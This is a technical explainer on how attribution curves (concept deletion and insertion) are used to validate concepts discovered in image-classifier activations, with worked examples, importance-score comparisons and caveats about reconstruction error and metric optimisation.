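# Validating discovered concepts with attribution curves, and how far the validation can be trusted

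## What an attribution curve is and what it is meant to show

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a score for each class of object, through a series of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called its activation for that input. Concept discovery methods find recurring directions in these activations without using labels. A person or another model then names each direction, for example "grass" or "dog's muzzle", based on the inputs where it is strong. Researchers offer the named directions as an explanation of how the network reaches its output. An attribution curve is a plot for testing that explanation. The tester removes the concepts, or puts them back, in the explanation's order of importance and records how the output changes.

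The test is needed because an activation can contain a concept that the rest of the network ignores. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a St Bernard in a picture with grass. A grass direction may be needed to describe the activation, even though the later layers may identify the breed from the dog alone. Someone who saw grass on the list of discovered concepts could wrongly conclude that the network uses it to help recognise the breed.

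Human judges can also reject a correct explanation. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, a paper on explaining image classifiers, point out that a network may have learned to detect cows by the grass around them. An explanation that highlights the grass would then be correct, but a judge who expected to see the cow highlighted would mark it down. In both cases, the explanation should be judged by its faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what the model computes, and the only way to test that is to interfere with the model.

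### Discovering concepts by factorising activations

To study one layer, researchers cut the network f in two at that point. The first part, h, takes the input x to the activation a = h(x), and the second part, g, takes the activation to the output, so that f(x) = g(h(x)). They run n inputs through h and stack the resulting activations, each a row of p numbers, into a matrix A. Concept discovery approximates this matrix by a product of two smaller ones:

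A ≈ UVᵀ

The k columns of V are the concept vectors, which are directions in the space of activations. Each row u of U corresponds to one input, and its entry u_i, the concept coefficient, is the strength of concept i in that input's activation. The product uVᵀ is the reconstruction, the activation rebuilt from its concepts alone. The residual is the difference between the activation and its reconstruction.

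Fel and colleagues showed that three common methods for image classifiers minimise the same quantity, the squared difference between A and UVᵀ, and differ only in their constraints on U and V. K-means clustering assigns each activation one concept, the centre of the nearest cluster. Principal component analysis (PCA) requires concept vectors to be at right angles to one another and picks the directions along which the activations vary most. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) forbids negative entries, so each activation is a sum of parts that cannot cancel one another. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), the usual tool for language models, is a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features, called latents, from a large learned set.

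These restrictions limit which concepts a researcher can find. K-means cannot describe an activation in which two concepts occur together. Fel and colleagues note that PCA can miss the dog's head in a collection of dog pictures, because a feature that every picture shares adds nothing to the variation. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) lets a concept be a subspace of several dimensions instead of requiring it to be a single direction.

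The second half of the network, g, appears in none of the three factorisation objectives, nor in the standard training of an SAE. All of them reward a good description of the activations, regardless of what the later layers do with them, which is how grass gets onto the St Bernard's list. Vielhaben and colleagues could directly compare where a concept was present with where it contributed to the class score, because they worked at the last hidden layer. There the raw score for a class (its logit) is a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant, so each concept has an exact share in it. For every concept, they drew one map of where in the image it was active and another of where it contributed to the score. Over test images from ten classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the activity maps and the positive part of the contribution maps had a mean correlation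 of 0.45. They took this as a reassuring sanity check, which it is, but with a correlation of that size, many concepts could still be present while contributing little or nothing to the score. In their example of a police van, the part of the activation that no concept covered corresponded mainly to the background. It was slightly active and lowered the class's score.

### The cumulative curve and the graded curve

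An attribution curve can be cumulative or graded. The cumulative form involves many concepts and needs an importance score for each, which estimates the concept's contribution to the output. In concept deletion, the tester starts from the full activation, sets the coefficient of the highest-scoring concept to zero, runs g on the result and records the output, then repeats this with each remaining concept in order of score. Concept insertion starts from an emptied activation and restores the concepts one by one in the same order. If the scores are faithful, the deletion curve should fall early and the insertion curve should rise early. Papers usually summarize each curve by the area under it (AUC), which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

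Suppose three concepts contribute 6, 3 and 1 to a logit of 10, and the contributions are additive. Deleting the concepts in the right order, largest first, gives logits of 10, 4, 1 and 0. Deleting them in reverse order gives 10, 9, 6 and 0. Both curves start at 10 and end at 0, so only the values in between carry information about the ranking.

The graded form involves one concept, which the tester removes by degrees. The activation becomes a − λu_iv_i, where v_i is the concept vector and λ runs from 0 (untouched) to 1 (gone), and the plot shows the output against λ. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, a review of the field, describe a close relative of this edit, which subtracts either some multiple λ of the concept vector or the activation's whole projection onto it. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*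 (2024) supplies a reason for choosing the projection. The paper treats removal as an optimisation problem: find the activation a′ closest to a for which vᵀa′ = 0. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the change must lie along v, and the constraint then fixes its length:

a′ = a − (vᵀa / vᵀv) v

So the projection is the smallest edit that removes the concept, and a graded curve can also include partial removals. The two recipes are the same when the concept vectors are at right angles and the coefficients are plain projections. Otherwise they can give different curves. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025), a study of single neurons, lists zeroing, scaling and clamping (holding a value fixed) as possible edits. Scaling by 1 − λ is the same edit the graded curve uses.

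Weakening a concept gradually, rather than removing it all at once, shows the shape of the response. Two concepts may lower the output by the same amount when removed entirely but differ along the way. The output may fall steadily as one weakens, yet barely change as the other weakens until some threshold is passed. Where g is linear, every graded curve is a straight line, so its shape adds no information.

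"Attribution curve" has no fixed definition in the literature, and a reader who searches for the phrase will miss most of the work. Fel and colleagues use the terms "C-Deletion" and "C-Insertion", while Vielhaben and colleagues use "concept flipping". Similar terms can also refer to different things. In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026), "insertion" and "occlusion" are rules for computing a concept's importance score, by adding only that concept to an empty representation or removing only that concept from a full one. Neither rule involves a curve. The order of insertion can also be confusing. Fel and colleagues write that concepts are inserted in order of increasing importance, but in their figures a larger area under the curve is better, which makes sense only if the important concepts go in first.

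The vertical axis can also show the activation of a concept instead of a class score. *Decompose the model* (2024) deletes concepts at one layer and measures a concept at a later one. If certain earlier concepts contribute to a later "dog nose" direction, then deleting them in order of attribution should reduce the activation along that direction. In the paper's experiments, the activation fell faster with this order than with a random one.

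### From flipped pixels to removed concepts

Attribution curves predate concept discovery and were first used to grade heatmaps, which colour each pixel of an image by its importance for the classification. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) flipped the pixels of handwritten digits in the order of their scores and tracked the classifier's answer. In one trial, they computed which pixels in images of a 3 counted as evidence against the answer "8" and flipped those first. At some intermediate fractions of flipped pixels, the classifier identified the 3 as an 8.

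Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended pixel flipping to colour photographs. They replaced square regions of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, starting with the most relevant region and stopping after 100 regions, or 15.7% of the image. They did this for 5,040 images from each of three data sets, repeated it ten times to average out the randomness, and compared every heatmap method with a random order of regions. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the layers to the pixels, produced the steepest decline on all three data sets. Heatmaps made from plain gradients did worse than the random order on one of them. This result helped justify the procedure because it showed that a plausible method could fail the test.

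Petsiuk and colleagues gave the two metrics their present names in 2018. Their deletion metric sets pixels to zero a few at a time and plots the probability of the predicted class against the fraction removed. Their insertion metric starts from a blurred copy of the image and sharpens it pixel by pixel. On ImageNet, with the ResNet50 classifier, heatmaps from their own method scored 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for the gradient-based method Grad-CAM.

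A year later, *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to concepts. Its method, ACE, took 50 training images from each of 100 random ImageNet classes. It segmented each image three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces, to capture textures, parts and whole objects, and passed each segment through Inception-V3, a standard image classifier of the time. K-means then grouped each class's segments into 25 clusters by the similarity of their activations. ACE kept the 40 segments nearest to each cluster's centre and discarded clusters that were too small or came from only a few images. The remaining clusters were the concepts. Each concept's importance score was the share of the class's images whose class score would rise if their activations moved slightly in the concept's direction.

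To check these scores, the team borrowed two measures from work on pixels. The "smallest sufficient concepts" are the smallest set that is enough for the network to predict the class, and the "smallest destroying concepts" are the smallest set whose removal makes it predict wrongly. On 1,000 validation images from the same classes, the network reached about 80% of its original accuracy with only the five highest-scoring concepts. Removing those five made it misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly. The team also drew the curves with the concepts in random order and in reverse order.

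A further experiment tested the network on collages made by pasting segments of a class's four top concepts at random places on a blank image. The network could recognize a zebra, for example, from scattered patches of its skin. It classified more than 80% of the collages correctly for 20 classes, and more than 40% for over half of the classes. A random guess among the thousand classes would almost never be right.

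These are strong effects, but ACE removed concepts by deleting pieces of the image, and the pieces differ in size. Five concepts out of at most 25 can cover a large part of an image, and almost any classifier will fail on what is left. Vielhaben and colleagues therefore repeated the destruction test with the fraction of deleted pixels on the horizontal axis. They noticed that even on this axis, the sharpest possible drop comes from a method that assigns the entire object to one concept, which provides no more information than an ordinary heatmap. PCA came close to this in their comparison. Accuracy fell with the first concept and then levelled off, because PCA had found only one concept that mattered.

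### Four claims that a curve may support

Papers cite a good curve in support of conclusions that differ a great deal in strength. Four are worth keeping apart:

1. Encoding: the concept is present in the activation.
2. Dependence: the output depends on the concept.
3. Ranking: the concept matters more than the others do.
4. Naming: the human name describes what the direction responds to.

The concept coefficient already measures encoding, so no curve is needed for that. Encoding is also easy to achieve, since Yeh and colleagues observe that even a random direction in activation space yields scores with some information about the class. A flat deletion curve is not evidence against encoding. If the network ignores the lawn behind the St Bernard when it classifies the image, the curve for grass will be flat even though the activations encode grass.

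The curve most directly tests whether the model's output depends on a concept, because the tester changes the concept and watches the output. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* formally states that erasing a concept should ideally change the model's answer wherever that answer was the concept, and leave all its other answers unchanged. Most deletion curves plot only the first effect, which an edit that wrecks the whole activation would also produce. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical treatment of such interventions, models ablation (setting a concept to a replacement value and rerunning the network) with a single intermediate variable that records whether the concept has been removed. This account leaves out the values the concept can take and what the network does with them, so even a clean ablation result can establish that a network uses a concept but not how.

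To test a ranking, the tester has to compare different orders of concepts, because the drop from removing one concept is not enough. Sometimes no order is better than another. Yeh and colleagues describe a toy model whose output is the exclusive-or of m independent binary features, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. The output is certain when all the features are known, but if any one is missing, a guess is no better than a coin toss. Whichever order the tester chose, a deletion curve for this model would drop to chance at the first step, and an insertion curve would stay at chance until the last. The deletion curve would therefore look excellent even though the ranking was arbitrary.

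The curve gives the least support to the concept's name, because the tester subtracts a vector and the curve would be the same whatever that vector was called. Yeh and colleagues describe a classifier that tells cats from dogs by colour alone, in data where 90% of the cats are white and 90% of the dogs are black. A direction learned from pictures of cats will then lie close to the direction for white. Removing it would make the curve fall as expected, even though "cat" is the wrong label for what the classifier relies on.

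An attribution curve does not validate the name given to a concept, even when people agree on that name. Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 participants to describe ACE's concepts in one word, and on average 56% gave the most frequent word or a synonym. For one concept, 19 participants wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". The deletion curve for that concept is the same under either description.

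## Checking the reconstruction and ranking the concepts

Before drawing a curve, a tester needs to check how much of the model's output is preserved when the concepts replace the activation, and to rank the concepts by importance.

### Comparing the output on the reconstruction with the original

To score concepts, Fel and colleagues feed the reconstruction uVᵀ, instead of the activation a, into g, the second half of the network. Their curves therefore describe g(uVᵀ), which is not quite the same model as f(x) = g(a). The tester can measure the gap by running g on both a and uVᵀ and comparing the results. Suppose g is linear with no constant term, and the logit is 10 for the original activation and 6 for the reconstruction. The residual, a − uVᵀ, then contributes the other 4, which no ordering of the concepts can account for. A curve drawn on the reconstruction falls from 6 to 0, as if the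 concepts explained the whole logit. If the tester instead subtracts the concepts from the original activation and leaves the residual in place, the curve falls from 10 to 4 and shows the gap.

Residuals are large in practice. Fel and colleagues factorised the penultimate-layer activations of three image classifiers, using 16,000 images for each of ten ImageNet classes. They measured the relative error of the reconstruction, which is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 if every activation is replaced with zero. The error ranged from 0.54, for PCA on ResNet50, to 0.84, for k-means on the smaller network MobileNetV2. NMF, the method they preferred overall, scored between 0.57 and 0.75.

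A large residual need not change the output much, because the later layers may hardly respond to it. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, from September 2026, puts a limit on the damage:

output error ≤ L × reconstruction error

Both errors are root mean squares over a set of inputs. L is the Lipschitz constant of g, the largest factor by which g can stretch the distance between two activations. The paper tests the bound on a ResNet-50 with five discovery methods and with 5, 25 and 50 concepts. Just before the final layer, the output error was 25% to 27% of the bound, and one stage earlier it was 9% to 11%. Most of the residual lay in directions to which the final layer responds weakly. At the earlier stage, errors at different places in the image also partly cancelled when the network averaged over them. The bound is therefore valid but loose.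 Since the direct comparison takes only one extra run of g per image, there is little reason to rely on the bound alone.

An average can also hide a class on which the reconstruction fails. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) started from images that a ResNet-34 classified with 100% accuracy and replaced their activations with reconstructions. With reconstructions from *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022), a method based on NMF, the network classified only 40% of the "Train" images correctly. A deletion curve for that class would mostly describe a predictor that disagrees with the model.

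Bhusal and colleagues go further and argue that a small reconstruction error gives no control over predictions at all. Their example is a linear classifier that multiplies its logits by a constant before converting them to probabilities. If the constant is large enough, a tiny residual can change the probabilities a great deal. Their claim is too strong in general, because the multiplier is fixed in any one trained network and the bound above accounts for it. But a loose bound is little help when two classes have nearly equal scores, since a small error can then reverse the prediction.

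### Completeness

Researchers call a set of concepts complete if it is enough to recover what the model does. The best-known score comes from *On Completeness-Aware Concept-based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), an earlier paper by Yeh, Kim and others, which also introduced ConceptSHAP. They measure how strongly each concept is present in an activation, set weak values to zero and normalise the rest. A small decoder, trained for the purpose, turns these values back into an activation, and the original g classifies it. The completeness score is

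η = (accuracy from concepts − chance accuracy) / (model's accuracy − chance accuracy)

If chance is 10%, the model reaches 90% and the concepts alone reach 70%, then η is 60/80, or 0.75. ConceptSHAP uses Shapley values, explained below, to divide this total among the concepts. A concept gets a large share if adding it to other concepts tends to raise η.

This score has two weaknesses as a check on the reconstruction. First, it counts agreement with the true labels, so it can miss disagreements between the model and the concept-based predictor. If the model errs on one fifth of the images and the predictor errs on a different fifth, η is 1 although the two disagree on 40% of images. Second, the decoder is trained, so it can exploit any class information in the concept values, including information that the original network does not use.

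The *Unifying Framework* paper separates these issues. Its fidelity error compares the model's outputs with those of the reconstructed predictor, without using labels. Its model completeness error is the smallest error that any function of the concept values could achieve in reproducing the model's outputs. It is impossible to try every function, but in the ResNet-50 tests, newly fitted functions reduced the error by at most about 9%. As far as those fits could show, most of the information missing from the reconstructed output was also missing from the concepts.

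Importance scores are also called complete if they add up to the model's output, after adding a constant for the output when every concept is zero. The paper bounds their total error by the fidelity error plus an additivity error, which is the gap between this sum and the reconstructed output. If everything after the concept coefficients is linear apart from a constant, the additivity error is zero for several common scores. The sum then equals the reconstructed logit, so any difference from the real logit comes from the reconstruction.

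A set of concepts can reach perfect completeness without explaining anything. PCA with as many components as the activation has dimensions leaves no residual, and neither does a list of the layer's neurons. *A Unifying Framework* also notes that Vielhaben and colleagues' decomposition is exact when the leftover subspace counts as one more concept. A low completeness score is therefore a good reason to reject a set of concepts, but a high score is weak evidence that the network computes with those concepts rather than another set spanning the same space.

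### Scoring each concept

Once the reconstruction passes, the tester needs an importance score for each concept. Let G(u) = g(uVᵀ) be the reconstructed output as a function of the k concept coefficients u. For some of the scores, the tester weakens all the concepts at random by multiplying each coefficient by its own random number between 0 and 1. In the table, m is the list of these numbers and u⊙m the list of weakened coefficients.

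| Score | Formula for concept i | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, as in TCAV | ∂G/∂u_i | How fast the output rises as the concept gets slightly stronger |
| Gradient times coefficient | u_i · ∂G/∂u_i | That rate, multiplied by how much of the concept is present |
| Integrated gradients | u_i · ∫₀¹ ∂G/∂u_i(αu) dα | The same product, with the rate averaged as all coefficients grow together from zero |
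| Occlusion | G(u) − G(u with u_i = 0) | The drop in output when this concept alone is missing |
| Total Sobol index | E[Var(G(u⊙m) given every m_j except m_i)] / Var(G(u⊙m)) | The share of the output's random variation that involves this concept, alone or with others |
| Shapley value | Σ_S s!(k−s−1)!/k! · [G(S and i) − G(S)] | The average change when this concept joins, over all orders of adding the concepts |
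| RISE | E[G(u⊙m) given m_i = 1] | The average output when this concept stays at full strength and chance weakens the rest |

In the Shapley formula, S runs over every set of concepts that leaves out i, s is the size of S, and G(S) is the output with only the concepts in S present. With 25 concepts there are about 34 million sets, so researchers estimate the value from a sample. ConceptSHAP uses the same formula with the completeness score η in place of G.

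The scores differ when the output does not respond in proportion to a concept. Suppose an output rises from 0 to 1 as a concept's coefficient increases, then stays at 1. If the coefficient is 3 and the output has already levelled off, the gradient is 0, so gradient times coefficient is also 0. Removing the concept lowers the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives 1. Integrated gradients also gives 1, because its average includes the part of the path where the output was still rising.

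The plain gradient can also put concepts in the wrong order when the output is linear, because it measures the effect of adding more of a concept, while deletion removes the amount already there. Suppose two concepts have coefficients 0.1 and 2, and one unit of each adds 5 and 1 to the logit, respectively. The gradients are 5 and 1, so the first concept ranks higher. But the contributions are 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and 2 × 1 = 2, so the second concept should rank higher. Deleting in gradient order takes the logit from 2.5 to 2 and then to 0, whereas deleting the second concept first takes it from 2.5 to 0.5 and then to 0.

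TCAV, the older method behind the first row and the source of ACE's importance scores, loses even more information because it keeps only the share of inputs with a positive gradient. If only a linear layer follows the concepts, each concept's gradient is the same for every input, so its score is either 0 or 1. Ranking 25 concepts this way gives at most two groups, and the tester has to order the concepts within each group by some other rule.

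### The optimality theorem for the penultimate layer

Fel and colleagues prove that, for concepts in the penultimate layer, four of these scores produce the best possible deletion and insertion curves: gradient times coefficient (which they call gradient input), integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE. Their proof uses matroids, structures in which taking the best remaining item at each step gives the best overall result. The same conclusion follows from a shorter argument.

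Since the logit y is linear in the penultimate activation, with weights w and a constant b for the class, replacing the activation by its reconstruction gives

y = b + Σ u_i (v_i · w) = b + Σ c_i

where c_i = u_i (v_i · w) is the contribution of concept i. Deleting any set of concepts lowers the logit by exactly the sum of their contributions. After one deletion, the logit is lowest if the tester removed the concept with the largest contribution. After two, it is lowest if the tester removed the two largest, and so on. Sorting by c_i therefore gives the lowest possible logit at every step, and no other order can produce a smaller area. Insertion works the same way, with the largest contributions producing the highest logit at every step.

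It remains to show that each of the four scores sorts the concepts by c_i:

- The gradient with respect to u_i is v_i · w, so gradient times coefficient is c_i.
- The gradient is constant along the path from zero, so integrated gradients also gives c_i.
- Removing concept i changes the logit by c_i, which is its occlusion score.
- RISE keeps concept i whole and weakens the others by half on average. Its score is ½c_i plus an amount that is the same for every concept.

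The Shapley value also equals c_i, since adding the concept changes the logit by c_i whatever else is present. The Sobol index loses the sign of the contribution, because weakening concepts independently at random gives each a share of the variance proportional to c_i². If three concepts contribute 6, −4 and 3, the Sobol index removes them in that order, and the logit goes 5, −1, 3, 0. Sorting by contribution gives 5, −1, −4, 0. The two orders coincide only when no negative contribution is larger in magnitude than a positive one.

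The theorem applies to the logit rather than the probability. If a concept adds 3 to the logits of both the correct class and its closest rival, its contribution is large, but removing it may barely change the probability of the correct class because both logits fall by the same amount. The theorem also assumes that a concept is removed by setting its coefficient to zero, and using another replacement value can change the best order.

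The argument holds wherever the concept vectors came from. A researcher could draw V at random, fit the coefficients, rank the directions by c_i and obtain the best curves possible for that set. The same arithmetic held in the *Unifying Framework* experiments, where three of the scoring rules added up to the reconstructed logit with an error below 0.00002 for PCA, NMF, k-means and an SAE, although the four methods find quite different concepts. An optimal score in the penultimate layer shows that the tester sorted the c_i values correctly, but it is no evidence that the model itself uses those concepts.

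The size of the area is also unreliable evidence, because it depends on how the contributions are spread. Suppose one concept vector points along w and all the others are at right angles to it. The first concept then accounts for the entire logit except the constant, so the deletion curve drops to b in a single step. No set of concepts with positive contributions could do better on deletion in one step without overshooting, even though this concept is only the class score.

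In earlier layers g is nonlinear, so the scores can disagree and a good curve is harder to obtain. The 2026 experiments give an idea of how much the scores can disagree. With a nonlinear decoder and 50 concepts at the penultimate layer, the additivity error was 0.09 for gradient times coefficient, 2.40 for adding each concept alone and 4.46 for occlusion. The gradient rule's small error means that its scores nearly sum to the output, not that they predict what happens when a tester removes one concept. The theoretical limit for the same case was 1,726, which is far too high to help a tester choose between the rules.

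### Experiments that compare rankings

CRAFT (2022) made the first large comparison of concept rankings using concept curves. It ranked the same ResNet50V2 concepts by Sobol index and by TCAV score, then removed or restored them in each order and recorded the logit. The test used 100,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images and was repeated with five seeds. The Sobol order gave steeper deletion and insertion curves for concepts found with NMF, PCA and two other factorisation methods.

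Fel, Picard and colleagues had expected the result because gradients in deep networks are noisy, and get noisier the further the chosen layer is from the output. The linear case suggests a simpler explanation for at least part of it. TCAV doesn't account for how much of a concept is present, so it would do worse than a score based on contributions even if the gradient had no noise. The experiment shows that Sobol indices do better than TCAV, which is a weak baseline, and it did not include occlusion or gradient times coefficient.

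A year later, Fel and colleagues compared eight importance scores across the blocks of a ResNet50. Besides deletion and insertion, they measured how well the scores of randomly chosen concepts predicted the effect of removing those concepts together. All three measures were best at the end of the network, and partly for that reason they recommended the last layer for concept explanations. But their own theorem gives another reason for the trend, which is that the network becomes linear near the output and concepts are then easy to rank. Better curves at the last layer therefore do not show that the concepts found there explain the network better.

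*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) avoids the reconstruction gap by placing SAEs inside an image classifier, so that the later layers receive only the reconstruction. The reconstructed predictor is then the model in use, and its ImageNet accuracy is less than 3% lower than that of the same network without the SAEs. The classifier is a B-cos network, whose layers have no constant terms and multiply each input by a matrix that depends on that input. Every logit is therefore an exact sum of concept contributions, even for concepts from early layers.

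An exact sum does not guarantee a good deletion order here, because removing a concept changes the input to the later layers, which changes the matrix and the contributions of the remaining concepts. The deletion curve is therefore a more informative test here than in the penultimate layer of an ordinary classifier. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues ran this test on 50 ImageNet classes with eight images each. Deleting concepts in order of their contributions lowered the top logit and overall accuracy faster than deleting them in order of gradient or Sobol indices, and the advantage was larger at earlier layers.

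They insist that such comparisons use one fixed set of concepts from one layer. When contributions add, a set contributing 6, 3 and 1 yields a steep curve, while ten concepts contributing 1 each can only yield a straight line, however good the ranking. Comparing one method's concepts and ranking with another's would therefore mix the effect of the set with the effect of the order, whereas with a fixed set only the order can change the curve.

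Sobol indices were still at a disadvantage because Parchami-Araghi and colleagues estimated them with only four sampling designs, whereas CRAFT used 32 for its small set of concepts per class. Using more was impractical because the SAEs had 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, and even four designs took more than 32,000 runs through the network for each image. The result is good evidence that Sobol indices are impractical at this scale, but weaker evidence that a well-estimated Sobol ranking would be worse. Work on language models often replaces occlusion with a gradient approximation called attribution patching, also to reduce computation.

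At an early layer, accuracy collapsed after only a few concepts were deleted. These concepts were active on every image. The researchers suspect that they represent the average activation, which the SAE needs for every reconstruction because it has no constant term of its own. If so, deleting them would damage the activation of any image, and the collapse could make a ranking method look better than it is. The researchers repeated the test without deleting these concepts. The sudden collapse disappeared, but their ranking still beat the others.

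The second curve is more useful for explaining a particular class. The network fails without the always-on concepts, but they cannot explain why it predicted "dog" and not "bus". The first curve alone would show mostly that the network depends on its average activation.

### Concepts and rankings optimised for the curve

A curve is weaker evidence if the method used the same measurement to choose the concepts or their order. Bhusal and colleagues add the model's predictions to the usual NMF objective, so that their method, FACE, minimises

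½‖A − UVᵀ‖² + λ · KL(p‖q)

Here p and q are the class probabilities that the model gives on the original activation and on the reconstruction, respectively. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q departs from p, and λ sets the weight of this second term. A small KL guarantees similar predictions, because the absolute differences between p and q add up to at most √(2·KL).

This design makes sense because the usual NMF objective ignores the classifier, and many factorisations can fit the same activations about equally well. A criterion besides reconstruction is needed to choose between them, and the model's own predictions are a reasonable one. In tests of preserved accuracy, FACE's reconstructions kept all the original classifications, including those for "Train".

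Using the insertion curve as proof of success is then a problem, because its last point, with every concept restored, is the output on the full reconstruction, which the KL term has already pushed towards the model's output. On "Train", the accuracy curve ends at 100% for FACE and at 40% for CRAFT. If the two curves had the same shape and differed only in height, FACE's area would be two and a half times as large even if it ranked the concepts no better. Reporting the end point separately from the shape would show which had improved.

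The choice affects what a reader learns about the model. For the same rabbit classifier, CRAFT's top concept was the head and FACE's was the fur on the body. Bhusal and colleagues regard the fur as closer to the model's reasoning because FACE scores higher on faithfulness. They may be right, but the faithfulness score and the objective that selected the fur both reward agreement with the classifier's output. Independent evidence for the fur would have to come from another test, such as editing the fur in images not used in the factorisation.

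A method can also optimise the insertion and deletion AUCs directly. The argument for this is that researchers who accept these areas as the measure of faithfulness have little reason to optimise a substitute and hope that the areas improve. For a fixed set of concepts, the optimised curve would also show how far any other ranking falls short of the best one found. Ordinary practice already includes some of this optimisation, since a concept's occlusion score is exactly the drop at the first step of a deletion curve that begins with that concept.

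In the penultimate layer, searching for a better order gains nothing, because sorting concepts by contribution is already optimal. In earlier layers, a search has many orders to try, since 25 concepts can be ordered in more than 10²⁵ ways. Some of these orders may score well because their first few removals produce an activation unlike any in training, which makes the network's output erratic. If the method can also change the concepts, it can move towards the degenerate solution described above, in which a single direction carries the whole class score.

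The drops on an optimised curve are still real effects of removing those concepts from that model. But as a test of the method, the curve is no better than accuracy on training data. It becomes informative again if the tester first fixes the concepts and their order, then draws the curve on new images with a form of removal that the optimisation did not use.

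## Drawing and reading the curve

After fixing the concepts and their order, a tester draws the curve by editing activations and rerunning the network. Papers differ in where they remove a concept, what output they record and how they reduce the curve to a number. Any of these choices can change which method looks best.

### The procedure

For a network cut into h and g, with k concepts, the steps are:

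1. Choose inputs that played no part in discovering the concepts. Compute the activation and the concept coefficients for each.
2. Choose the output to record, such as the logit of the predicted class, and the replacement value, such as zero. Run g on the untouched activation and record the output y₀.
3. Compute an importance score for every concept and sort the concepts from highest to lowest.
4. Set the coefficient of the first concept to the replacement value, run g and record y₁. Keep that concept out, remove the second, record y₂, and go on to y_k, when no concept is left.
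5. Average each of the k + 1 values over the inputs.
6. Space the averages evenly on an axis from 0 to 1 and compute the area with the trapezoid rule: AUC = (y₀/2 + y₁ + … + y_{k−1} + y_k/2) / k.
7. For insertion, start with every concept removed, restore the concepts in the same order, and average and compute the area as before.

The formula in step 6 is a weighted average of the recorded outputs, so the AUC has the same unit as the output. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) likewise defines the insertion score for pixels as the expected class score over the restored sets of pixels, with trapezoid weights.

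### Four concepts, worked in full

Suppose a logit of 8 is the sum of contributions of 4, 3, 1 and 0 from four concepts, and removing a concept means setting its coefficient to zero. Deleting the concepts in order from largest contribution to smallest gives logits of 8, 4, 1, 0 and 0. The area is (4 + 4 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 2.25.

| Procedure | Logit at each step | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Delete, largest first | 8, 4, 1, 0, 0 | 2.25 |
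| Delete, smallest first | 8, 8, 7, 4, 0 | 5.75 |
| Delete, average of all orders | 8, 6, 4, 2, 0 | 4 |
| Insert, largest first | 0, 4, 7, 8, 8 | 5.75 |
| Insert, smallest first | 0, 0, 1, 4, 8 | 2.25 |

The average curve for random orders can be calculated without simulation. A random order removes a quarter of the logit per step on average, so the mean curve is a straight line from 8 to 0, and its area of 4 is the baseline for the 2.25. Four concepts have only 24 possible orders, and one of them gives an area of 2.25, so a perfect score on a single input could easily be luck.

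### When insertion adds information

For each order in the table, the insertion and deletion areas add up to 8. At each step, insertion has restored exactly the concepts that deletion has removed, so if contributions add, the two logits sum to 8 at every step. For such a layer, either area can be calculated from the other, and reporting both adds no information.

When concepts interact, the deletion and insertion areas no longer have to sum to the full logit. Suppose the logit is 8 if at least one of two concepts is present and 0 otherwise. Deletion gives 8, 8, 0 and insertion gives 0, 8, 8, so both areas are 6 and their sum is 12. If the logit is 8 only when both concepts are present, deletion gives 8, 0, 0 and insertion gives 0, 0, 8, so both areas are 2 and their sum is 4. A sum above the full logit suggests that the concepts can substitute for one another, and a sum below it suggests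 that they depend on one another. Deletion alone would make the first pair look unimportant and the second look crucial, although each pair accounts for the whole logit.

For any network, the insertion AUC for a ranking equals the deletion AUC for the reversed ranking, provided that insertion and deletion use the same replacement value. This is because inserting concepts in one order passes through the same sets of concepts as deleting them in the opposite order, but in reverse.

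The insertion AUC minus the deletion AUC, a popular summary, therefore measures how much worse deletion gets when the ranking is reversed. Its average over all orders is zero, and it is also zero for both pairs above, where neither order is better. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), a paper on pixel rankings, uses this difference as its final faithfulness score. It sets deleted pixels to zero but starts insertion from a blurred image, so its two curves do not pass through the same inputs, and the difference need not average zero over random orders.

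### Removing a concept from pixels, activations or weights

*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) sorts deletion tests by where they remove a concept, how they remove it and what they measure. ACE, for example, sets pixels to a constant value and measures accuracy, whereas other tests set a concept coefficient to zero and measure the logit. The paper argues that all such tests are unreliable because nobody knows the right way to delete a concept, and the edited input or activation may be unlike any that occurred in training. This is a serious objection to treating a single curve as correct. It matters less when comparing curves that differ only in the order of removal, although an unusual activation can still affect one order more than another.

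Removing a concept in pixels lets the whole network process the edit, including the layers before the one the concept comes from. It also lets a tester compare concepts from different layers on one scale, the share of the image deleted. But the concept must occupy its own region of the image. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a method for scoring concepts that the user defines with example images, gives the example of a golf ball, whose dimples and round shape overlap. Deleting those pixels removes both concepts, so the curve cannot separate their effects.

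Removing a concept from the activations can take out the dimples and leave the roundness in the same place. This tests a discovered concept more directly, since the concept is a direction in activation space. However, the curve covers only the part of the network after the chosen layer, and the edited activation may be one that no image would produce.

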